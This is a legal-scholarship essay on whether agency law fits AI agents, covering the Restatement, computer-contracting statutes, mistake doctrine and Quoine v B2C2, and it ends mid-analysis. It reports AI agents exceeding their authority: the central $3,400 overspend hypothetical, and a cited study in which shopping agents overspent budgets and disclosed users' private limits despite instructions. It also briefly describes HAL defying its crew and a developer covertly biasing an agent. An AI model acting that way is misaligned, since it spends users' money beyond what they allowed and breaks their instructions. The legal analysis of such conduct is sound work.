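# Agency Law for AI Agents: Users, Excess of Authority and Partial Liability of the System

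## What the law of agency does, and the people involved when software acts for a user

The law of agency governs cases in which one person acts for another. Courts use it to decide whether a contract that an assistant signed binds the employer, whether a company must pay for an accident its driver caused, and what a broker owes a client. *From Fidelity to Precarity* (Westbrook, 2024) traces these rules to Roman family law and the customs of medieval merchants. Companies could not do business without something like these rules, since a company cannot sign a contract itself.

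An AI agent is software that takes a goal from someone, plans the steps and carries them out. It can search, fill in forms, send messages and make payments. This resembles the work of a human assistant, and the shared word "agent" adds to the likeness. If the system does something its user never allowed, any resulting loss must fall on the user, on the company that built the system, on the outsider who dealt with it or, as some legal scholars have proposed, partly on the system itself. Agency law is the obvious place to look for rules on who bears it, because courts have spent centuries deciding cases about assistants who went beyond their instructions.

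### The definition

American courts usually begin with the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of judge-made law in numbered sections. The Institute is a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, so the Restatement binds no court, but courts widely follow it. Agency law differs little between the states. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, adds in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* that common-law countries may differ less on agency than on other subjects.

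Section 1.01 defines agency as a fiduciary relationship between a principal and an agent. It arises when the principal indicates that the agent should act for the principal and "subject to the principal's control", and the agent agrees to do so.

Both sides must therefore agree, but they need not sign anything. Their consent may be informal or implied (Kleinberger, 2011, *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency*). What they call the arrangement also matters little. If a contract has one party take legal steps for the other, under the other's control, a clause denying that this is agency has no effect.

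Acting on someone's behalf differs from merely dealing with them. A shop that sells a traveller a suitcase is dealing with the traveller, while a friend who uses the traveller's money to buy the suitcase for them at the shop is acting on the traveller's behalf.

Control means that the principal can give the agent new instructions during the work and can end the agent's authority at any time, even if this breaches a contract between them. The US Supreme Court relied on this element in *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013). The sponsors of a successful California ballot measure wanted to defend it in federal court after state officials declined to. The Court held that the sponsors were not the state's agents because California had no control over how they ran the case and they owed the state no fiduciary duties.

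Lawyers call an agent's duty of loyalty "fiduciary". Under section 8.01, the agent must act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. The agent therefore may not take a secret commission from the other side, compete with the principal, or use the principal's confidential information for private purposes, unless the principal agrees after hearing the relevant facts. For software, the duty matters more as a guide to interpreting instructions. Instructions always leave gaps, and DeMott treats the duty of loyalty as the benchmark by which an agent should read them.

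In law, a "person" is anything with legal personality, which is the capacity to hold rights and duties, own assets, sue and be sued. Human beings have it and so do companies, which can be principals or agents. DeMott describes an agent as an extension of the principal's legal personality, meaning that within the scope of the relationship, the agent's acts count as the principal's own. Software currently has no legal personality. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) call it a paradox that AI systems can act so independently and still not be persons in law. Scholars dispute whether such a system could nevertheless meet the definition of an agent.

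### Three relations

Agency involves a principal, an agent and a third party the agent deals with. If a builder sends a buyer to a timber yard, the builder is the principal, the buyer is the agent and the yard is the third party.

The law sets out what the builder and the buyer owe each other. The buyer must stay within the authority the builder gave, follow lawful instructions (section 8.09), and take reasonable care. A buyer who breaks these duties may have to compensate the builder and give up any profit. The builder owes less. The builder must keep to their contract, deal fairly, and cover the costs the buyer ran up within the authority given, so the buyer may have to bear the cost of an unauthorised purchase.

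The question between the builder and the yard is whether the builder has to take the timber and pay for it. Desai and Riedl (2026) explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that if principals could keep the good bargains their agents made and disown the bad ones, no seller would deal with an agent. So a principal sometimes has to honour a contract they never authorised. Westbrook describes an 1883 Arkansas case in which the manager of a butcher's shop agreed, without authority, to sell some hides, then ran off with the payment. The court made the shop's owner deliver the hides because the owner had presented the manager as someone to trust.

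The buyer and the yard usually owe each other nothing under the contract. If the yard knows that the buyer is acting for the builder, and the buyer has authority, the contract binds only the builder and the yard. A buyer who conceals the builder's name or existence becomes a party too, because the yard could rely only on the buyer's credit. A buyer who lacked authority can also be liable for the deal. If software takes the buyer's place, the yard cannot sue it, and it has nothing to pay with. Proposals to make AI systems liable are largely attempts to give people in the yard's position a claim against the system.

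### Contracts and harm

The timber case concerns a contract, and contract cases depend on authority. A separate rule covers torts, which are civil wrongs such as negligence or fraud. Under section 7.07, an employer is liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, and the employee remains liable as well. For this purpose, an employee is an agent whose manner and means of working the principal controls or has the right to control.

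These tests often give different results. The builder's lorry driver may have no power to buy timber for the builder, but the builder is still liable if the driver carelessly hits a cyclist on a delivery. In 1853 the US Supreme Court held a railroad responsible for an engineer's negligence in driving on the wrong track, even though the company had not asked for this. The employer is not liable when the employee follows an independent course of conduct that is not meant to serve the employer at all.

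The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1881 that vicarious liability ran against the "instinct of justice". The rule survived, partly because courts wanted companies to supervise the people who act for them. For AI agents, whether the user is bound by a purchase is a separate question from who pays when the same system damages someone's business or reputation.

### What "agent" means to lawyers, economists and computer scientists

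Lord Herschell complained in the House of Lords in 1897 that "no word is more commonly and constantly abused than the word 'agent'". *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the line, and the word is still commonly misused.

In law, an agent represents another person, with legal consequences for that person. Economists use the word more loosely. The classic definition, from Michael Jensen and William Meckling in 1976, requires only that one person engage another to perform a service and delegate some decisions to them. Economists study the problems that arise because the agent has its own interests and the principal cannot see everything the agent does. Sitkoff (2013) describes the resulting losses, known as agency costs, and points out that removing the agent's discretion is a poor solution, since a principal can rarely specify in advance what the agent should do. Economists also analyse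 company directors as agents of shareholders, but according to the Restatement's introduction, that relationship lacks the defining features of "true agency".

Computer scientists require even less of an agent. In the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, an agent is "just something that acts", though they expect a computer agent to perceive its surroundings, adapt to change and pursue goals with some independence. Lists of artificial agents have included robot vacuum cleaners and smart thermostats for years. The theory doesn't require anyone's consent. It also leaves out third parties, as Desai and Riedl observe, and attaches no consequences to exceeding one's authority.

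The term "AI agent" comes from computer science and confers no legal status. A legal agent is a person who has agreed to act on another's behalf and under that other's control. A system can be an agent in Russell and Norvig's sense, and can create the principal-agent problems that economists study for its user, without being a legal agent. Kolt treats the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue their goals reliably and safely, as a new form of the principal-agent problem. But a court cannot determine from this comparison who owes what to whom.

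### From computer-made contracts to agents that spend money

Leon Wein argued in 1992 that intelligent machines left to run unattended should bear liability separately from the humans in charge of them. In *Can Computers Make Contracts?*, Allen and Widdison (1996) imagined a merchant whose computer quotes a price using a formula it has developed itself, accepts an order, ships the goods and debits the buyer's account. The merchant never learns of the sale. It was unclear whether there was a contract, and with whom, because a contract traditionally needs an intention on each side and they had trouble finding the seller's. The computer was not a legal person, the merchant did not know about the sale, and it seemed strained to find the merchant's intention in a program that had made the decision by itself. Radin (2000) raised a related worry, that a person clicking through an interface does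 not fit the traditional picture of two minds meeting.

For years, legal questions about software acting for a user mostly concerned ordering systems. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which could order groceries or book flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser. Werbach points out in *Agents, Inc* that AI agents now enter into contracts, carry out financial transactions and write to strangers. The protocols that support them have also developed quickly. But *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that current protocols can establish only that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, not under what legal authority it acted or who bears responsibility for it.

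### The people involved, and a trip for $3,400

The user is the person or business that sets an AI agent to work. The provider is the company that develops or runs the agent and offers it to users, typically under terms of service that disclaim perfect performance. Often several parties share the provider's role. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, list a company that trains the underlying model, another that hosts it, a developer who builds a product around it, and suppliers of the tools it uses, each of whom shapes what the system does. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, calls such background parties "shadow principals" and argues that current agency law has no adequate tools for dealing with them.

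The third party is anyone else who deals with the AI agent or suffers harm from it. This is usually a seller, who may well be using their own software.

A business can also be the user, when it uses a system to deal with its customers. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available. The airline refused to honour it, and a tribunal in British Columbia rejected its argument that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives". The airline was in the user's position and the customer was the third party. When a consumer sends an AI agent to shop, the same rule applies with the positions reversed.

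Desai and Riedl describe a user who asks for two weeks in Bora Bora and within an hour has a wonderful trip booked and paid for. An example where the purchase goes wrong is more useful. A user tells an AI agent to book a trip for at most $2,000, and the AI agent buys a non-refundable one for $3,400. The user did not approve the higher price. The seller saw an ordinary order in the user's name and did not know about the limit.

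Does the contract bind the user, so that the seller keeps the $3,400? If it does, can the user recover the extra $1,400, or the whole price of a trip they cannot afford, from the provider? If it does not, the seller has held a place for a customer who was never bound to pay, and someone has to bear that loss. The user might also decide to take the trip after all, and a court would then have to decide whether approving the booking afterwards makes it binding. A human assistant who had done the same thing would have broken the duty in section 8.09 and could owe money to the employer or the seller. Under current law, the AI agent cannot owe money to either.

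## Whether an AI system can itself be a legal agent

An AI system cannot be a legal agent under current American law. A court deciding who pays for the $3,400 trip would not treat the AI agent as the user's legal agent, regardless of how capable the system was. It is harder to say whether the law should stay this way, because some of the reasons for the rule are much better than others.

The argument for the rule has five premises:

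1. A legal agent must be a person in law.
2. It must have assented to act for the principal.
3. It must act under the principal's control.
4. It must owe the principal fiduciary duties.
5. It must be able to answer for a breach, both to the principal and to third parties.

An AI system that fails any one of these is not a legal agent. DeMott, the Restatement's lead drafter, defended this position in a 2026 article, *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency*. She calls such software an "instrumentality" that one party makes and another puts to work, and the legal agent of neither. On this view, it makes no legal difference that the system can work without supervision. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) gives a largely approving account of DeMott's article.

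### Personhood

Section 1.04 of the Restatement defines a person by the capacity to hold rights and owe duties. Under comment e, an official note to that section, a program lacks that capacity and so cannot be a principal or an agent. It is an "instrumentality" of the person who uses it.

The definition also excludes trusts and estates because, as Powell points out in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, they cannot hold rights or bear liabilities directly. Animals are excluded too. In one of the comment's illustrations, an owner trains a dog to collect beer from a local shop and pays for it afterwards. If the dog goes to the shop one day without a command, the owner still owes for the beer, although the dog is not an agent. DeMott notes in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that maritime law sometimes makes a ship itself liable, but the ship does not control "its" lawyer, so it remains an instrumentality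 in agency law. A thing can therefore have some legal standing in one field and still be unable to take part in an agency relationship.

Comment e leaves some room for change, as Powell points out, because it classes programs as instrumentalities only "at present". The Restatement's notes rely on a 2000 article by Joseph Sommer, who gave four reasons why a programmed machine cannot be an agent: it owes no duties, it has no will because it only follows its programming, nobody can sue it, and it has no interests of its own. Powell objects that Sommer was thinking of simple automated programs. Autonomous systems can plan and cope with events nobody anticipated, so Powell would recognise them as persons for the purposes of agency law.

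Powell's argument answers only one of Sommer's reasons, the lack of a will. On that point the argument is strong, because a system that compares hotels across a dozen websites and revises its plan when one sells out is doing more than following a script. But the ability to plan does not give a system duties or give an injured person anyone new to sue. Those things come from law. According to Mik, personhood comes from a legislature's decision, not from computing power.

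Seng and Tan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, also conclude that an AI system cannot currently be a legal agent. They relied partly on the claim that all existing software agents were "Weak AI", unable to handle a wide range of new tasks, and therefore had no true autonomy. That no longer describes the leading systems. Desai and Riedl call agents built on language models open-ended, with no apparent limit to the actions they can generate. Seng and Tan's conclusion still holds, because they also argued that even a conscious machine would not be a legal agent until the law recognised it as a person.

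An Australian judge tried to take a similar step without waiting for a legislature in 2021, when he accepted that an AI system called DABUS could be the inventor named in a patent application. Seng and Tan thought the evidence of the system's autonomy was thin. An appeal court reversed the decision the following year, and the English Court of Appeal had already refused to treat DABUS as an inventor.

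The best-known challenge to this definition comes from Chopra and White's *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). They point out that software may now make a choice that its user would not have made, and that the law of authority exists to deal with that problem in human assistants. They would therefore let a program have authority to make contracts for its operator without giving it legal personality. The program would own nothing and have no rights, but courts would decide whether it had authority for its acts, as they do for a human agent.

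### The rule about minors

Chopra and White find support for treating an AI system as a legal agent in agency law's rules on children. A child usually cannot make a binding contract for herself, but she can make one for her parent. DeMott agrees that a minor can bind a principal, provided the minor has a minimum of physical and mental ability. The contract binds the principal, so the principal's capacity to contract is the one that matters. Courts once applied the same reasoning to married women, who could not contract for themselves.

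Seng and Tan argue that even a child must understand enough to consent to being an agent and to carry out the task, a requirement they trace to English cases from 1700 and 1818. This is their reply to the suggestion that agency law could require as little of software as it does of a child. They also cite a Restatement example in which a parent lets a child use the internet and the child orders something. The child's order binds the parent, but the computer is not the parent's agent, because it is not a person.

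The rule about minors does not fully support Chopra and White's argument, because a child who cannot make contracts is still a legal person who can own property and be sued for harm she causes. The rule excuses her lack of only one legal capacity, but software has no legal capacities at all.

Still, the requirement of understanding now does little to exclude software. A system that can compare fares and explain the refund terms can do most of what a court would look for in a twelve-year-old sent to buy a ticket. The remaining difference between them is legal status, so anyone who wants to exclude software has to show why that status matters, based on what the other premises require of an agent.

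### Assent

Desai and Riedl treat assent as a basic obstacle. People build and launch an AI agent, but it does not agree to serve anyone, so agency law has no rule to explain how the relationship begins.

Consent looks like the easiest requirement to get around, since it may be implied and courts usually judge it by outward words and conduct. An AI agent that is told to book a trip and replies that it will has produced the same words as a human travel clerk, and courts don't usually examine the clerk's state of mind either.

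But the clerk's words matter because the clerk could have refused the job and, by accepting it, takes on duties. The system's reply commits at most the provider, which chose to offer a service that accepts instructions in this way. That is a reason to ask whether the provider is the user's agent, but it does little to show that the software is.

A legislature could also pass a statute deeming an AI system to have assented to its user's instructions. Legislatures have made larger changes to agency law. At common law, an agent's authority ended automatically when the principal lost mental capacity, so people could not appoint someone to act for them during a future illness. DeMott notes that every American jurisdiction has now changed this rule by statute. A statute on AI assent would be easy enough to draft, but it would achieve little by itself. A human agent's assent creates duties, so the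 statute would also have to specify who owes those duties and who pays when the system breaches them.

### Control and divided loyalty

Control is a smaller obstacle. A principal must have the right to direct the agent's work, and paying for it or benefiting from it is not enough. DeMott illustrates this with *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), in which a website had published a false claim that a woman possessed looted paintings. A sponsor had given the site's operator $8,000 but had no right to control what he published, so the court held that he was not the sponsor's agent. A user who can tell an AI agent to change hotels, or to stop, has more control than that sponsor had.

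However, the user shares this control with others. Cheong and colleagues contrast the human agent, who owes undivided loyalty to one principal, with an AI agent shaped by both the user and the several companies behind it. Some of that influence may work against the user. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a developer who sets up a shopping agent to favour retailers that share revenue with the developer, using background instructions and connections to other software that the user never sees.

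Agency requires loyalty. *An Overview of Agency Doctrine* (DeMott and Tan, 2025), a survey of mainly American and English law, calls the relationship "categorically fiduciary". Seng and Tan find it hard to see how code could owe a duty of loyalty, or how anyone could enforce one against it. A program will not take loyalty into account unless someone has designed it to be loyal.

However, much of fiduciary law deals with the agent's temptation to enrich itself, and software has no bank account to receive a secret commission. That temptation is the provider's. Divided loyalty is also a weak argument against calling something an agent, because if it ended the agency, the most disloyal agents would escape their duties. A travel clerk who takes a kickback from a hotel, for example, is a disloyal agent and therefore owes the money to the customer.

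Lee takes a position between these views. She thinks that shadow principals undermine the aims of agency law, but she would redesign the law's tools rather than abandon them. A redesigned duty of loyalty would have to bind the provider. If a provider steered the user towards the $3,400 trip in return for a kickback from the seller, the provider would have the money, so a duty that bound only the software would give the user nothing to collect.

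### Answering for a breach

Agency law requires an agent to be someone a court can give judgment against, but it does not require the agent to be solvent. A penniless student can be a legal agent, even though a shop that deals with the student has nobody worth suing if the student turns out to have had no authority. Mik summarises DeMott as arguing that an agent must have assets of its own because it can be liable for the losses it causes, which goes too far if taken literally.

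Seng and Tan explain why software cannot be the agent. A human agent who exceeds her authority breaches the warranty of authority, a promise that the law reads into her dealings with the third party. A program cannot make a promise, and nobody could enforce one against it. The travel seller could try suing the program's owner instead, but if the user owned the program, the user would be both principal and agent. If the developer owned it, the developer would become the user's agent simply by having written software.

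The seller may also find it hard to identify which agent to sue. Seng and Tan note that one artificial agent may consist of several others, some cooperating and some competing. One program might search for the trip, another might compare prices and a third might pay. The user sees a single assistant and would struggle to say which program broke the $2,000 limit.

Companies once raised similar problems. The law dealt with them through registration, publicly disclosed share capital and, in some cases, compulsory audits, so that people who deal with a company can find out what resources back it. A legislature could in principle set up something comparable for AI systems. Shawn Bayern argues in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017) that company law might already allow an indirect version. He accepts that AI systems are not persons under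 current law. But an agreement can bind a company to act on whatever a program decides, and the program could then do through the company much of what a legal person does. Powell adds that state legislatures could easily prevent this.

The best reason for requiring an agent to be a legal person is that an agent must be answerable for what it does. Agency law divides losses among the principal, the agent and the third party, each of whom can be sued. If the agent is software that cannot be sued, only the other two can share the loss, even if the law calls the software an agent.

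### Agency by degrees

Autonomy comes in degrees, and perhaps legal agency could too. The essay *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* proposes applying agency law to AI and updating that law over time. An earlier version of the idea appears in the official commentary to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law on electronic contracts. The commentary describes an "electronic agent" as a tool, but adds that courts might read the term differently if machines came to act "autonomously, and not just automatically". A system that planned and bargained for its user would then come closer to being an agent than a simple ordering program, which would remain a tool.

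The legal scholar Simon Chesterman objects that this approach fails where systems are most autonomous. David Vladeck illustrates the problem in *Machines Without Principals* with HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that turns on its crew. Vladeck argues that HAL begins as an agent but becomes the agent of nobody once it defies its instructions and decides to kill. If that is right, agency law would stop covering a system once it disobeyed its instructions and did something terrible.

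Seng and Tan raised almost the opposite objection. They thought software had too little autonomy to be an agent, because it always stays within limits that people have set, however strange the results look. One of their examples was the first Ariane 5 rocket, which veered off course 37 seconds after launch because of a simple software error and was destroyed at a cost of about $370 million. Another was AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. One of its moves against the champion Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to commentators but turned out to be brilliant.

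Both objections conflate two kinds of autonomy, discretion and freedom from control. An investment manager may choose every share in a client's portfolio and still be the client's agent, because the client can give new instructions or end the arrangement. A system can likewise have wide discretion without creating difficulty for agency law. But if nobody can redirect or stop a system, as with HAL, it is not under a principal's control, and Chesterman's objection succeeds. The AI agent that bought the $3,400 trip probably did not have freedom from control, since the user could have stopped it at any time before it paid.

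Vladeck also overstates what happens to a human agent who disobeys. An employee on a frolic, meaning a personal pursuit during working hours, may commit a tort for which the employer is not liable, but this does not necessarily end the employment. Similarly, an agent who buys something against instructions has breached a duty but usually remains the principal's agent.

Treating software as an agent is meant to take AI's independence seriously, but the frolic rule could then give users a new way to avoid paying for what their systems did. DeMott wrote that a malfunctioning program is not like an employee on a frolic. If the program is an instrument, a fault that nobody foresaw has the same consequences for the user as a fault in any other equipment, but if it is an agent, the user can argue that it went off on its own.

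### What would change if the system were an agent

Supporters of treating AI systems as legal agents mostly have contracts in mind, where doing so could help the user. Chopra and White give the example of a program run by eBay that bids for a buyer up to a maximum price. Seng and Tan describe the scheme as separating three kinds of error. In a specification error, the buyer gives the program the wrong rule. In an induction error, the program enters a contract that the buyer did not authorise. In a malfunction error, faulty software or hardware fails to carry out the buyer's rule.

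On the agency theory, the buyer bears the cost of a specification error. For the other two kinds of error, the buyer or the seller bears the loss at first, but can then recover it from eBay because eBay has the most control over the program. Chopra and White think that if the program were treated as a tool, the buyer would initially bear the loss from all three kinds. In the example of the unwanted trip, the mistake is the user's if they typed $20,000 instead of $2,000. If the system misread a price in another currency, Chopra and White's approach suggests that the provider should ultimately bear the loss.

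Seng and Tan answer that this result does not require agency law. eBay in effect runs one program for the buyer, another for the seller and a third to settle the sale. Each is a tool of the party it serves, and eBay is responsible for malfunctions because it developed and operates all three. This answer works well for eBay but is less reassuring for the trip, where the AI agent and the seller's website may come from unrelated companies. No single platform is then responsible for the whole sale, so the user needs a good claim against the agent's provider, despite the disclaimers in its terms of service.

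Agency would also subject users to a much less welcome rule, imputed knowledge. The law generally treats a principal as having notice of facts that the agent knows, if those facts are material to the agent's duties. This stops people from avoiding inconvenient facts by having someone else read them. Suppose a customer's human clerk reads on the seller's website that the hotel pool is closed for repairs, and books the hotel without telling the customer. The customer cannot later complain that the seller kept the closure secret.

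The rule could reach very far if applied to AI agents. Mik explains that developers and users might be liable as if they knew all the material information that a system had received, processed or inferred, and perhaps whatever it could reasonably have inferred. DeMott sees a possible benefit, because it is hard to prove what a company knew when the relevant information passed through an opaque system, and imputation could "simplify litigation" by making that proof unnecessary. But DeMott also warns that people who call these systems agents because the word seems natural may not want all the legal consequences, including imputation.

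Mik is more doubtful, because the doctrine developed for knowledge in human brains. What a neural network has absorbed is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and is difficult to extract. It is also unclear whether software can "know" anything.

That doubt is stronger for facts the model absorbed in training than for text it read during the task. If the AI agent opened the hotel's page during the booking, a log may show exactly what text it received and when, which is better evidence than courts usually have about a clerk's memory. But a model may have processed a news report about the hotel's finances long before the user signed up, and no log of the booking would show whether it could have recalled the report. Requiring that a fact be material would exclude most of what a model absorbs in training, but the report might well be material. A court could sensibly impute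 only what the system read during the task, but it would then be creating a new rule for software, not simply applying agency law.

*The Phantom Agent* (2026) argues that courts can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, and attribute it to people, without making the system a person. DeMott also accepts some borrowing from agency law. Apparent authority, for example, might help to decide who is liable when a business presents a tool to the public as if it could act for the business. Mik suspects that this adds nothing, since the user of a tool is already liable for it. But DeMott warns against picking rules from agency law one at a time, which carries the "risk of unmooring legal terminology from the doctrinal specifics that anchor its meaning". A court that adopts the rule binding principals to their agents' contracts, but overlooks the agent's own liability,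 unintentionally removes one of the third party's protections.

### Agency law as a source of design goals

Agency law can also be useful to people who accept that software is not a legal agent. Kolt uses it, together with the economics of delegation, as an analytic framework. If a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, the instruction does not settle which methods are off limits, when the system should report back, or whether it may pass part of the job to another system. Courts have answered such questions about human agents for centuries, and designers can use those answers as a starting point. Kolt thinks the law's enforcement methods will carry over less well, because incentives, monitoring and penalties may not work on systems that act very fast and at great scale, and whose decisions people cannot interpret.

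Desai and Riedl go further in separating the law's aims from its methods. They treat agency law as a specification, a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, which engineers can pursue in their own way. Riedl and Desai (2025) observe in *AI Agents and the Law* that both agency law and engineering start from the recognition that people under-specify what they want an agent to do. The law fills the gaps with duties backed by penalties. Penalties do not deter software, but engineers can build in behaviour that the law can only require.

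A human agent, for example, has a duty to inform the principal of anything the principal needs to know, but can easily withhold it. Desai and Riedl think a designer can leave an AI agent very little room to disobey. Limits on authority may also be easier to enforce through software. An AI agent told to buy two pints of blueberries at no more than $4 a pint cannot buy anything unless the shop's systems allow it, and those systems could check who the principal is and how far the agent's authority extends. A shop dealing with a human agent often has to take the agent's word for both.

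Desai and Riedl find the largest gap in loyalty, because the standard computer-science account of an agent contains nothing like a fiduciary duty or a rule against conflicts of interest. They want developers to make both part of their alignment work. They insist equally that doing so does not make the software a legal agent, and they worry that describing software as a human representative helps people who want to claim that it is conscious.

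This approach avoids most of the difficulties with personhood and assent because a design goal, unlike a legal duty, need not be owed by anyone. But a design goal does not give anyone a right to sue. A provider could agree with all of Desai and Riedl's article and still build a booking system that favours hotels that pay the provider. The user would lose money to a disloyal system, but any claim to recover it would have to be against the provider.

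## Two other accounts: the system as the user's tool, and the provider as the user's agent

If the software that bought the $3,400 trip is not a legal agent, a court still has to attribute its order to a person, which it can do in two main ways. On the tool account, the AI agent is the user's instrument, and its orders are the user's own. On the provider account, the company that runs the AI agent is the user's legal agent, and the software is the company's instrument. DeMott's classification of software as an instrumentality is compatible with either account because it leaves open whose instrument the software is.

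### Statutes that treat the system as a tool

Most American law on this point comes from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), which the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted as a model for the states to enact. *From Chatbot to Checkout*, the Future of Privacy Forum's 2026 overview of AI shopping agents, reports that 49 of the 50 states have enacted it.

Section 2 defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that can start or respond to a transaction "without review or action by an individual". An AI agent that finds a trip and pays for it easily fits this definition. The drafters regarded an electronic agent as a tool with no will of its own, so they reasoned that whoever uses it is responsible for the results.

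Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions", and an electronic agent and a human being can also form one. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts* has the same wording. This resolves Allen and Widdison's puzzle about the merchant who never learned of a sale. The drafters found the merchant's intention in the programming and use of the machine.

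Under Section 9, an electronic record or signature is "attributable to a person if it was the act of the person". This sounds circular, but the drafters' comment clarifies that a person's acts include those of the person's electronic agent, so nobody can ascribe an order to the machine itself. The drafters gave three examples: a person types their name on an emailed order, an employee types it "pursuant to authority", and a computer programmed to reorder stock sends an order when the inventory data fall within set parameters.

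In these examples, the employee has authority and the computer stays within its parameters. None of them involves a computer that ordered something outside those parameters, probably because the drafters assumed that programs could not do this. Since the examples don't cover the AI agent that ignored a $2,000 limit, its user could argue that the order was not the user's act at all. A court would probably reject this argument, because the drafters also wrote in their introduction that machines bind the people who use them, whether or not anyone reviewed the transaction.

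The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 is more cautious. Under its electronic agent provision in the U.S. Code, a contract does not lose its legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress thus left attribution to other law. A U.S. Code (2011) provision also preserves existing rules on people's rights and obligations, except requirements that contracts be on paper. The federal definition of an electronic agent, also in the U.S. Code, depends only on whether someone reviewed the action at the time. A user who approved a general plan in the morning and was asleep when the AI agent paid has therefore still used an electronic agent.

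The newest text is the *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted in 2024 and published with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). It has no force until a country enacts it. Unlike the American drafters in 1999, the Commission expressly covered non-deterministic systems, which can give different outputs for the same input, as an AI agent built on a language model may.

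Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they have not, the law attributes an action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", and nobody can deny attribution "on the sole ground that the outcome was unexpected". That answers the trip buyer's argument. However, the guide separates attribution from liability. Attribution establishes that the order came from the user and not from the machine, but the user can still argue that the contract is unenforceable, usually on the ground of mistake.

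### Errors and the law of mistake

Section 10 of the Uniform Act covers errors in electronic records sent between parties. If the parties agreed on a security procedure that would have caught the error and only one followed it, the one who did can escape the effect of the record. An individual can also escape the effect of an error they made in dealing with another person's electronic agent if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must give prompt notice, return what they received and not have benefited from it. This rule typically protects a shopper who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a website with no confirmation screen. The ordinary law of mistake governs all other cases.

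In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, a series for Stanford's CodeX centre, Stern and Greenwood interpret the rule for individuals as letting customers reverse a purchase if their AI agent gave them no way to prevent or correct its mistake. The Future of Privacy Forum interprets it similarly. If they are right, the trip buyer can cancel unless the AI agent asked for confirmation.

This reading is hard to reconcile with the text. The rule covers the individual's own error, and the trip buyer made none. It also applies to dealings with another person's electronic agent, but on the tool account the AI agent is the buyer's own. In its comment, the National Conference calls an error by an electronic agent a "system error", to which the law of mistake applies unless the parties had agreed on a security procedure. So the rule helps a user who types the wrong date into an airline's booking page,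 but probably not one whose AI agent types it.

American courts would then turn to section 153 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*. As Stern and Greenwood summarise it, a party can escape a contract because of their own mistake if four conditions hold:

1. The mistake concerned a basic assumption on which they made the contract.
2. It had a material effect that harmed them.
3. They did not bear the risk of it.
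4. The other party knew or had reason to know of it, or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, meaning extremely one-sided or unjust.

In their example, an AI agent books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer who is going to a conference in Paris, Texas. The French hotel would normally have no reason to suspect a mistake, but it might if the AI agent had left a note saying that the guest was coming for the conference in Texas.

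UNCITRAL offers countries an optional rule on the same problem. Under article 8, the other party cannot rely on a system's action if the user "could not reasonably have expected" it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The rule is optional because the drafters generally thought that existing law was adequate and worried about interfering with it.

The user's side of this test may become harder to satisfy as people learn how AI agents behave. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes a study in which AI agents shopped for a mobile phone. They paid substantially more than the user's maximum about 10% of the time, and nearly 20% of the time when the budget was mid-range. A user who knows this would struggle to argue that an overspend was unforeseeable. The AI agents also routinely revealed the user's private budget to the seller after being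 told not to. This could help the user, because a seller who has seen a $2,000 limit has good reason to think that an order for $3,400 is a mistake.

### Quoine v B2C2

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered how the law of mistake applies when two computer programs contract with each other. As far as the judges knew, no court had previously considered this question for algorithmic trading.

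Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. Its own software placed about 98% of the market-making trades, which keep a market supplied with buyers and sellers. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this software, so it lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders. By 19 April few offers to sell ether remained. Because of this shortage, the exchange's system classified two customers who had borrowed ether as possibly unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

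That price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Maxime Boonen, a director, had programmed its software to fall back on a price of 10 bitcoin per ether if the exchange supplied too little data. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, roughly 250 times what the ether was worth. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms made completed orders irreversible, and Quoine replied that the trades were invalid for mistake.

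In Singapore, one party's mistake about a fundamental term makes a contract void if the other party actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set the contract aside under equity, a more flexible body of rules, if the other party should have known and acted unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew about these trades at the time, because the programs made them around midnight.

Four of the five judges held that when deterministic programs make a contract, the relevant knowledge is the programmer's. They asked whether Boonen had set the fallback price knowing that only a mistaken person would accept it, and intending to take advantage of that. They would also have counted anything that Boonen, or whoever was running the program, learned before the trades. Boonen had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and did not know about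 the fault at the exchange. The defence therefore failed.

The majority found a further problem, which was that the two customers had been mistaken only about whether the exchange would work properly, not about a term of the contracts. To show that such a mistaken assumption is not enough at common law, the majority cited an English case in which a company settled a claim after mistaking the date a ship finished unloading. The other side noticed the error and kept quiet, but the settlement still stood.

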